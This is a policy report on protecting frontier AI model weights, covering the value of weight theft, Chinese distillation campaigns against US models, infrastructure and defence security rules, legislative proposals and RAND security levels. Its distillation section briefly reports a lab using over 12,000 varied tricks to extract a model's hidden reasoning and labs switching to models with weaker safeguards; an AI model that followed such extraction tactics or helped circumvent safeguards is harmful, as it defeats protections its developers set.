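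After four months the rival's own developers have caught up with the stolen model, and it is no longer worth running. The total gain over that period is half the square of the starting gap, or 4² / 2 = 8, where a one-month lead that lasts for one month counts as 1. Because the gap is squared, a somewhat larger gap makes a theft much more valuable, and a delay in getting the weights out makes it much less valuable.

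| What the rival steals | Gain when the copy is complete | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, copied at once | 4 months | 8 |
| Released model, copied over three months | 1 month | 0.5 |
| Unreleased model three months ahead of the released one, copied at once | 7 months | 24.5 |
| The same unreleased model, copied over three months | 4 months | 8 |

Even if nobody ever noticed the thief, an egress limit that stretches the transfer to three months would therefore remove about 94% of the value of stealing a released model, but only about two thirds of the value of stealing the unreleased one. The unreleased model's three-month lead is hypothetical, but such models exist, including Anthropic's Model 2, so an average based on released models may understate the American lead.

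A rival can stay closer to the US by stealing again before its copy is out of date. If it stole the newest released model every two months, it would trail by one month on average instead of four.

Stolen algorithmic insights work differently because they speed up the rival's own progress. If the rival's developers became 10% faster than the Americans, they would close a four-month gap in 40 months. At 25% faster, it would take 16 months. A steady leak of insights could do more lasting harm than a single theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such leaks could erode a country's technological lead.

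Some of the assumptions are doubtful. Progress comes in jumps, so a theft just before a breakthrough is worth less than one just after it. Open models are also only a rough stand-in for a rival state's best models, since the state may be keeping better ones secret.

The calculation probably understates the gain in one respect, because it assumes that the stolen model doesn't help the rival's own developers. The rival could use the model to write code and produce training data, and some of that benefit would remain after the model became outdated. But a lead in months is a poor measure of money gained, because a rival without the chips to serve customers may earn nothing from the model.

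### Copying a model through its answers

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The models include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

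The companies allegedly reached the models through "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide their origin. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists possible signs of such a campaign, such as accounts that run nonstop or new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits.

The advisory contains at least one error. It says that DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of them, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of V3. The mistake doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on every detail.

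Anthropic reported in September that since February 2026 it had found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including two that the advisory does not name, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
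| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | No total given | – | – |
| SenseTime | No total given | – | – |

The periods differ, so the totals are a poor ranking. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

In its June letter, Anthropic had attributed only 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. The campaign may have grown, because Anthropic says it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic may also have traced more accounts to Alibaba later.

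Most of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows customers only in summary to make imitation harder. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract the full reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. Both saved such exchanges to train their models.

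### What the accused say

China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had responded similarly in July, after US officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude to build Kimi K3. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the July statement, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had done any distillation while arguing that the practice was common in both countries.

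The companies have said less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment when Anthropic first accused them in February, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times when the newspaper covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). A former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic has since also accused, told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder".

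The ministry is right that American companies also distil. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained its models on output from OpenAI's. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used a Kimi model to generate some early training data for its own model. Anthropic's stronger complaint is about the use of fake identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys, which is wrong whatever one thinks of distillation.

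### How much ability distillation transfers

Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can give "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and using software tools, with fewer exchanges than these laboratories collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic wants Congress to penalise distillation, so it would help if independent researchers repeated the work.

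Kimi K3 is the most useful public case. The advisory says Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. On several benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but fell short of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it, and K3's results fit that view.

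Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of K3's performance came from Claude. The researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

One piece of evidence came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. A model might pick this up from Claude's answers on the public internet. If Moonshot was still forwarding requests at the time, some of the answers might have come from Claude itself.

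The companies' behaviour suggests that they find distillation worthwhile. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But Kratsios argues, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and countering distillation.

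### Why a state might still break in

Distillation may not be much cheaper than an intrusion. RAND puts the budget for an ordinary state hacking operation at up to $10 million. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million if each answer had 1,000 tokens, and about $76 million if each had 10,000. Alibaba probably paid a different amount, because it used Opus models and fraudulent accounts.

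The main advantage of distillation over intrusion is its lower risk. An intrusion may fail completely, while each exchange with a model adds a little training data. Distillation also breaks a company's terms of use more clearly than it breaks any criminal law, at least when the accounts are honestly paid for, and governments have been slow to punish it. A commentary in the national security law publication Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan against distillation would frighten Chinese laboratories.

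A state has the strongest reason to break in when it wants a model that isn't available to the public. A foreign company can't distil a model it can't query, so its government would have to get in through an approved user or steal the weights. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two such models.

**Secrecy** is another reason, since a state can run a stolen copy where the American company can't watch. When Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, Anthropic saw surveillance footage in them. A user probably linked to China's military had uploaded it to analyse one person's movements. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

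**Better defences against distillation** may also push states towards theft, as Anthropic expects. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose protections they judged weaker. If every leading company had strong protections, there would be no weakly protected model to switch to.

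The four-month gap already reflects whatever Chinese developers have gained from distillation. If better defences against distillation widened it to eight months, the total gain from one theft in the example would rise from 8 to 32. American companies that stop distillation without protecting their weights would make those weights a more valuable target.

The defences can also harm honest customers. The advisory recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, and Help Net Security adds that companies can move suspects to weaker models without telling them. A company that wrongly suspects a legitimate business would secretly be selling it worse answers.

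### Do chips and customers matter more than secrets?

A sceptic can argue that the US would keep most of its economic lead if its models leaked, and that it could lose the lead without any leak. Amodei supports part of this argument. He calls chip restrictions the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the US, because China makes few advanced chips itself and needs many to train more powerful models. Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation, since a company must still train its own model on the answers it collects.

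Investors seem to put a high value on things a thief can't copy. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and Moonshot at just over $20 billion in May, although open models such as Moonshot's were only about four months behind. Customers, chips and expected growth probably explain much of the difference, though political risk also lowers the price of a Chinese company.

Chinese companies have also won many users without any known theft of weights. On OpenRouter, a service where developers choose among models, Chinese models were used more than American ones in each of the 19 weeks up to 6 September, according to figures in the Global Times. These figures leave out the large contracts that companies sign directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't show that China leads the whole market. But nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the US government not to cut off their access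 to Chinese open models, which suggests that some customers will choose a cheap, open model even when a better one exists.

Talent is harder to separate from secrecy, because much of what a company knows is in its employees' heads. A laboratory that can train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters already has engineers who can make good use of a stolen idea, but they might have found it themselves a few months later.

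The sceptic's argument is weaker for government use than for sales, because a state that wants a model for its army or spies needs no customers and comparatively few chips. Know-how can also make up for part of a chip shortage. At the pace algorithms improved up to 2023, a rival that stole four months of algorithmic progress could do about 40% more with each chip. That would be valuable to a country with nearly enough chips, but would not come close to making up for having a tenth as many as the US.

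## What changes if AI companies count as critical infrastructure or defence industry?

As of December 2026, the US government has no critical infrastructure sector for AI, and frontier AI companies have to follow defence security rules only in their work for the military. Critical infrastructure status would mainly bring them government help. Defence contracts impose binding rules, but a company can avoid them by turning down the contracts. Congress would have to pass a new law to make every frontier company protect its model weights.

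### How a sector becomes critical infrastructure

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government groups them into 16 sectors, such as energy, finance and water. The Secretary of Homeland Security can recommend a new sector to the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report from an advocacy group that wants the president to add AI, lists four tests that CISA has proposed for such decisions:

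- The sector's assets and networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting them would do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules and institutions don't manage the sector's risks adequately.
- The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with the status.

AI probably passes the last test, and it comes closer to passing the second as more organisations depend on it. The first is harder to pass because AI has no clear boundaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes model developers, data centres, chip design, chip factories and even power lines built for a data centre. Many of these already belong to other sectors. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a narrower sector covering only AI data centres. That would be easier to define, but it could leave out the offices, laptops and staff through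 which a spy might reach algorithmic insights.

Each sector has a lead agency, which GAO, Congress's auditor, calls a sector risk management agency. Companies in the sector can get government help, often for free. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (August 2026), this includes security software, incident response and real-time threat intelligence tailored to the recipient. Such help would provide some of what Brianna Rosen wanted the government to share with AI companies.

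Critical infrastructure status itself imposes few duties. Electricity companies must meet cyber standards because Congress gave federal regulators power over grid reliability in 2005, not because energy is on the list of critical sectors. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA's rules take effect. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

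The 16 existing sectors also vary in how well they work. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that they were "all over the place", but he expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to count as critical infrastructure eventually. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects at least frontier models to count, though perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. The government may not need to create a new sector, because the Department of Homeland Security's ANCHOR-CI programme, introduced in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing ones.

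Hayden also predicted a fight over which agency would lead. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers CISA, which already manages eight sectors, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more influence over AI policy under President Trump. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a strategy, published in October, in which CISA would lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including superintelligence. Days later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

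### How defence contractors come under binding rules

A defence contractor accepts security rules when it signs a contract. For sensitive but unclassified information, the main scheme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon finalised in autumn 2025. Lawyers expect it to cover the entire defence industrial base, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI?*.

CMMC has three levels. Contractors with only basic contract information need Level 1, which has 15 simple requirements that they check themselves. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, such as restricted technical drawings. It has 110 requirements, and many contractors need an outside assessor to confirm that they meet them. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from a set that NIST wrote to defend against APTs, and government assessors check these. Classified work comes under separate, stricter rules,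 and both the company and the staff involved need security clearances.

Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly deceives the government about its compliance can owe three times the government's loss. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cyber requirements but had not met them. It adds that companies that prepared early gained an advantage over competitors.

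CMMC protects the government's information, so it doesn't cover the weights of a general-purpose model, which belong to the company that trained it. A company could protect every Pentagon document to Level 3 and still keep the weights of its newest commercial model on a weaker system without breaking any CMMC rule.

| | Critical infrastructure | Defence contractor |
|---|---|---|
| How a company gets the status | The government adds its sector, or adds the company to an existing one | It signs a contract |
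| Main effect | Help and coordination; most binding duties come from other laws | Binding security terms |
| What the status covers | Services the country depends on | Systems and information used for the contract |
| Can the company avoid it? | Not by its own choice | Yes, by refusing the work |
| Position of frontier AI companies in December 2026 | No AI sector | At least four have won Pentagon contracts |

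MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division* still listed the number of critical infrastructure sectors as 16 in November. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts made Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military suppliers but did not bring their research, consumer products or unreleased models under military security rules. If the military and commercial models use the same weights, a thief can steal the commercial copy, which is less well protected.

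### Why dependence raises the stakes

The more people rely on a model, the more harm an attacker can do through the company that runs it. Government use is growing, although many of the figures are old. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that federal AI contracts grew by almost 150% in the year to August 2023, to $675 million. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young, 64% of federal employees and 51% of state and local ones used AI applications at least several times a week.

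The US military and intelligence agencies now use AI for more than office work. US forces have used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in Iran, and the CIA has used AI to produce what its deputy director called its first autonomous intelligence report. In a January 2026 memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

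Software development is better evidence of dependence on recent AI models than banking or electricity. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day, and Microsoft's chief executive has said that AI writes about 30% of the company's code. If someone altered a coding model to insert subtle flaws, the flaws could spread into products whose users had never heard of the model. Banks also use AI to detect fraud and write code, and electricity companies use it to predict when equipment needs repair. But some of these systems are much older and simpler than frontier models, and banks have used AI against fraud for more than a decade, so counting them all would overstate how much infrastructure depends on OpenAI or Anthropic.

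The US government wants infrastructure operators to use more AI, partly for their own defence. In *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, Starks (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supported wider use in September but urged chief executives to monitor their AI agents. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the trend with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed them to attacks they still struggle to stop. They write that a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water, whereas a faulty model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert. They also expect AI to replace some staff, leaving fewer people who could step in if a system fails.

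Many organisations use the same few companies, so one attack can affect many of them. Suppose 1,000 utilities depend on one AI provider, and a successful attack on the provider affects every customer. That attack would affect all 1,000 utilities, whereas if each ran a separate system, a breach at one need not affect the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of a successful attack each year | Utilities affected in an average year | Chance that all 1,000 fail together |
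|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | 1% for each utility | 10 | Practically zero |
| One shared provider | 1% for the provider | 10 | 1% |
| One much safer shared provider | 0.1% for the provider | 1 | 0.1% |

The provider may protect its systems far better than a small water company could, which would reduce the average harm. But the country can cope with ten failures a year more easily than with a thousand on the same day, when there aren't enough repair crews or spare systems for all of them.

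Someone who stole a model's weights could study the exact model that a bank or utility uses and privately practise ways to make it misbehave, though the theft alone would not interrupt anyone's service. An attacker who altered the company's own copy could reach customers through a routine update, as the SolarWinds intruders did. If the company discovered the change, it might have to withdraw the model, which would cut off every organisation without a substitute.

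Attackers can also physically attack data centres. CyberScoop notes that Iranian drones have attacked Amazon's data centres. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reports that Gladstone AI, a consultancy, described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Egress limits and two-person approval, which protect model weights, would not stop a drone attack.

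### What Congress and the White House have done

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains three relevant provisions. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to write a security policy for its own use of AI, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. The policy must cover AI-specific threats and staff training.

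Section 1513 matters more to companies. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys, and then write it into its contract rules and CMMC. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the framework will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. This could close part of the gap in CMMC, because the framework covers the AI as well as the government's documents. The rules could reach a company's main research systems if "develop" includes training a general model that the Pentagon later buys, but they would not if it means only work on the military version.

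The provision does not bind companies until the Pentagon has written the framework and put it into contracts. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), so the security the framework requires could fall well short of what would stop a state.

Section 6601 has the broadest purpose but the least force. It directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to Lawfare. Companies outside the defence industry could also use this guidance, but they would be free to ignore it.

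Lawmakers have proposed further measures for the 2027 act. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, along with a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee's proposal would put one under secretary in charge of both the Pentagon's information systems and its cyber advice. Congress often changes or drops committee proposals before it passes the final act.

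A separate bill in the U.S. Congress, S.4656, focuses on theft. It would cover companies that develop or provide frontier models for the Pentagon, and would count theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them as an incident. A company could not exclude its commercial systems from such a rule as easily as it can under CMMC.

Congressman Latta's proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks or coordinate on delays that reduce those risks. Companies that are afraid to slow down first could then agree to slow down together without regulators treating the agreement as a cartel, though the amendment would not require them to agree.

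In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on promoting AI innovation and security. Khan describes the order as focusing on voluntary checks before a model's release. The same week, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a bipartisan discussion draft. Lawmakers circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so it had no legal force.

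States have moved faster. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is already in force and has its own penalties. Keith (2026) reports in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that the pressure for safeguards in Congress now falls on the members who take office in January. They may have to act without the president's support, since he rejected calls for AI regulation at the United Nations in September.

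### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

Both companies published plans for federal law in June 2026. Anthropic's plan is much more specific about theft. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic (2026) writes that a model "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". The covered companies would have to:

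- run a security programme that protects weights, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and insiders;
- describe it publicly in general terms and give the regulator full documentation on request;
- test their defences regularly, including the protection of algorithmic secrets, and tell the regulator what kinds of weakness they found;
- report the theft or malicious alteration of weights within 15 days of discovering it.

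The reporting rule would make it harder for a company to keep quiet, as OpenAI did after the 2023 intrusion. The public might still learn nothing, because Anthropic would exempt the reports from public records laws. The 2023 intruder did not take weights, so a company might not have to report a similar theft.

Anthropic's plan is weaker on how much security is enough. It says protection must be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but doesn't specify a RAND level or a class of attacker. It lists civil penalties for companies that skip evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or don't report incidents, but not for companies with poor security. A regulator would therefore find it harder to punish a company that honestly described inadequate defences than one that lied about its defences.

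According to Khan, OpenAI's blueprint would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. The evaluations would cover what a model might do, such as help with a cyberattack, not whether someone could steal it. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor each year to check their internal controls and whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A separate part of the blueprint covers cybersecurity across government.

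OpenAI's plan would not let CAISI block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic offers lawmakers several options, some of which would let the government stop a deployment or ask a court to do so. But blocking or delaying a release would not protect a model that a company is already using internally, which may be the model a spy wants most.

The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace them. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own plan. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws before CAISI has the staff and methods to do its job, leaving companies temporarily without working rules.

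### RAND's four models

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. They concluded that a successful regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. Regimes that were weak in any of these left more gaps. They then compared four ways to govern the security of frontier AI.

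| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

**Government-enforced standards** would need a new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Each high-risk developer would register its models, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for approval. Inspectors would visit, government hackers would test the defences, and the institute could fine a company or suspend its operations. This is the only one of the three formal regimes for which the RAND researchers explicitly set the goal of protecting against states. It would also cover every high-risk developer and cost the industry the most.

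**Authorisation for federal use** would extend FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Developers handling more sensitive government work would have to meet stricter rules, and outside assessors would check their compliance. This approach needs no new law and places no requirements on other companies. But developers can refuse to take part, so the government would lose suppliers if it set the requirements too high.

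Under **industry-led certification**, companies would write the standards together, submit to outside audits and appear in a public register. Their engineers know what is practical, and companies may follow rules more carefully if they helped write them. But they would have reason to keep the rules easy to meet, and a company that lost its certificate would mainly suffer damage to its reputation.

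Under **self-regulation**, the government would offer companies standards, threat intelligence, penetration testing and help vetting staff. This could start quickly and would impose no formal burden, but protection would remain uneven because each company would decide what to accept.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tried the four models on AI companies. The ranking is plausible, though, because it follows from what a company has to lose. A company that considers only its own interests will pay for a security measure if:

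cost < its own losses avoided + profit from government work that requires the measure + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Suppose a security measure costs a company $300 million a year and reduces its expected losses by $100 million. The company has a financial reason to adopt it only if something else, such as contracts or fines, makes up the $200 million difference. One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts would not be enough, because it is worth up to $200 million in total and only part of that is profit. If a regulator had a 20% chance of catching a company that skipped the measure, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. Penalties that rise with a company's revenue, as Anthropic proposes, could reach that size for the largest developers.

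Section 1513 resembles the federal-use model, and the June order resembles self-regulation with government help. Anthropic's plan has many of the elements of government-enforced standards, but it doesn't specify a level of protection against state hackers. No national rule in force comes close to the regime that the RAND researchers thought could defend against such hackers.

### Should the government require more security?

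Anne Neuberger thinks the government should require more of the companies. The main argument for her view is that a common rule would make each company spend more without putting any of them at a disadvantage to domestic competitors.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that companies working towards human-level AI are strategic sites that foreign intelligence services already target, so the government should not leave them to defend themselves. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and require disclosure and some secrecy for intermediate ones. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He thinks the work must begin before anyone is sure it is necessary, because secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while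 models improve within months.

His tiers would depend on qualities such as strategic planning and a model's tendency to keep its goals under pressure. There is no agreed way to measure these qualities, a problem Khan also finds in OpenAI's blueprint. A regulator could start with computing power and spending, as Anthropic does, but these only roughly indicate what a thief would gain.

The most serious objection is delay. According to Gupta, Rosen herself accepts that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow the development of models. A US law would slow American companies equally but would not slow Chinese ones.

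The four-month lead from the example of a stolen model gives a rough way to compare the two risks. If a rival stole the newest released model every two months, the average lead would fall from four months to one. Let p be the chance that such repeated theft would happen without stronger security, and d the delay in months that the security causes. If the security worked perfectly, it would preserve more of the lead than it cost as long as:

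d < 3p

If repeated theft is certain, a delay of up to three months is worth accepting to prevent it. If the chance is 50%, the limit is a month and a half. Security would not work perfectly, which lowers the limit, but hackers can also steal unreleased models, which raises it. A permanent slowdown in research would be much worse than a single delay, because the lost time would keep growing.

Some duties would hardly slow research. A company can report a theft, share test results with the government or let government hackers attack its network without cutting its researchers off from their models. The concern about delay therefore applies mainly to isolation and strict limits on access, and is a weak reason to reject all mandatory rules.

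Security rules could also **entrench incumbents**. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. The American Security Project argues that overlapping regulations already push the market towards a few large companies, which creates single points of failure. Security rules could therefore increase dependence on these companies, which is what made the rules necessary. A size threshold would spare most small companies, but they would face the same barrier when they grew past it. Arnold wants the government to share the cost, but funding only the leading companies could put them further ahead.

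Industry representatives would rather strengthen existing channels for sharing information than create new institutions. Chris Meserole, who heads the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee that this would be faster (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He is probably right about speed, but the Forum is voluntary and covers only its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which has a Pentagon contract, is not a member.

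The SC Media commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports the designation but warns against using it as a "regulatory hammer". It argues that companies should plan to recover from attacks, since fixed checklists soon go out of date. Recovery planning is good advice for a utility whose AI system fails, but it helps less with stolen weights, because the thief still has a copy after the company restores its systems.

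**Foreign talent** would suffer most under Arnold's clearance rules, since many leading researchers are not US citizens. Pressure for tighter checks is growing. In Mint's *AI national security threat*, Amy Kremer of the campaign group Humans First says foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information even without stealing a model. In early October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent US residence. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The reported accusations do not include working for a foreign government.

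If the accusation is true, the case supports regular sweeps for listening devices more clearly than it supports a ban on foreign staff. It also shows a limit of the compromise of requiring clearances only for employees who can copy weights. A recorder in a conference room picks up plans and research ideas, and anyone who can enter the room can leave one there. To prevent this through clearances, a company would have to vet nearly everyone in the building, and would lose many of the people whose ideas it was protecting.

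**State control** worries people because it could make AI research secret. US law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. A similar rule for AI methods could stop researchers from publishing safety work and prevent outsiders from checking a company's claims. Arnold, who has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, accepts these drawbacks only for the riskiest models. But the officials who decided which models were riskiest could classify the evidence for their decision.

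A government that can suspend a company for poor security could also use that power to settle other disputes. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the military was relying on Claude in its Iran campaign during a "bitter feud" with Anthropic. The feud was over the limits the company had set on military use. Anthropic's plan includes some protection against such pressure. The regulator might have to go to court before imposing a penalty, act only on listed violations and treat equally capable models alike. These safeguards would slow enforcement, but a company that could challenge an unfair order would have less reason to hide its weaknesses from inspectors.

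## What would it take to withstand the strongest state attackers?

A company that wants to stop most ordinary state operations (SL4) has to separate its model weights from the rest of its work and give fewer people access to them. To have a plausible chance against a state's top-priority operations (SL5), it has to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND thinks someone could already build a data centre that runs a finished model on such a network. Training a new model under the same conditions is much harder, and nobody has publicly shown that a company could do it without falling behind its competitors.

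### What SL4 and SL5 add to SL3

Under RAND's SL3, a company keeps its weights in a few restricted places, and staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. That software can have flaws, and a state with many zero-days will probably find one. At SL4 the company therefore builds its most important protections into specialised hardware, and at SL5 it cuts nearly all contact between the weights and the outside world. The table lists the main additions in RAND's 2024 benchmarks, the attacks they hinder, and the work they are likely to slow.

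| Area | SL4 | Added at SL5 | Attacks it hinders | Work it slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate storage for weights, with output limits built into hardware | A network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers | Remote break-ins, use of stolen passwords, copying weights out | Moving data and results in and out |
| People | A stronger insider-threat programme, with occasional integrity tests | Supervision of everyone who enters | Bribery, extortion, planted employees | Experiments that need direct contact with the weights |
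| Suppliers | Audits of code in hardware; only approved programs may run | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Supply-chain attacks | Adopting new tools and equipment |
| Hardware | Confidential computing; special devices for every outside interface | Mathematical checks of key components; defences against side channels | Reading weights from memory, cables or stray signals | Running the model at full speed, changing the machines |
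| Sites | More guards; no personal devices near the weights | Regular device inspections; most communication disabled in hardware | Planted devices, break-ins | Repairs and everyday office work |

An intruder can't use a stolen password to log in remotely to a network with no outside connection. But the copies of a model that serve customers have to stay online, and RAND thought in 2024 that protecting them at SL5 would require a new kind of device. It would resemble the tamper-resistant modules that protect encryption keys, but with an interface designed for AI.

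RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A smaller group lowers the risk that a foreign service recruits an insider. If the service has a one in a thousand chance each year of recruiting any given employee, and the chances are independent, its annual chance of recruiting at least one is 63% with 1,000 people but 3% with 30. The real benefit is smaller because the service would concentrate on those 30. RAND therefore adds protection at SL5 for executives and people who handle sensitive material.

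Some SL5 rules put the company's own access at risk. If the company loses its encryption keys, nobody should be able to recover them, because a recovery system would give attackers another way in. Engineers can't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault in a product.

Experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. They agreed much more about confidential computing, which protects model weights during use. RAND called it a major improvement that was feasible in the near term but not ready for production in 2024. Anthropic has since published design principles for using it to protect customers' data and model weights.

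RAND advises companies to put one level properly in place before they invest in the next, except for measures that take years. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so if either wants to reach SL5 this decade, it will have to start on the slowest SL5 measures while still finishing SL3.

### The SL5 Standard

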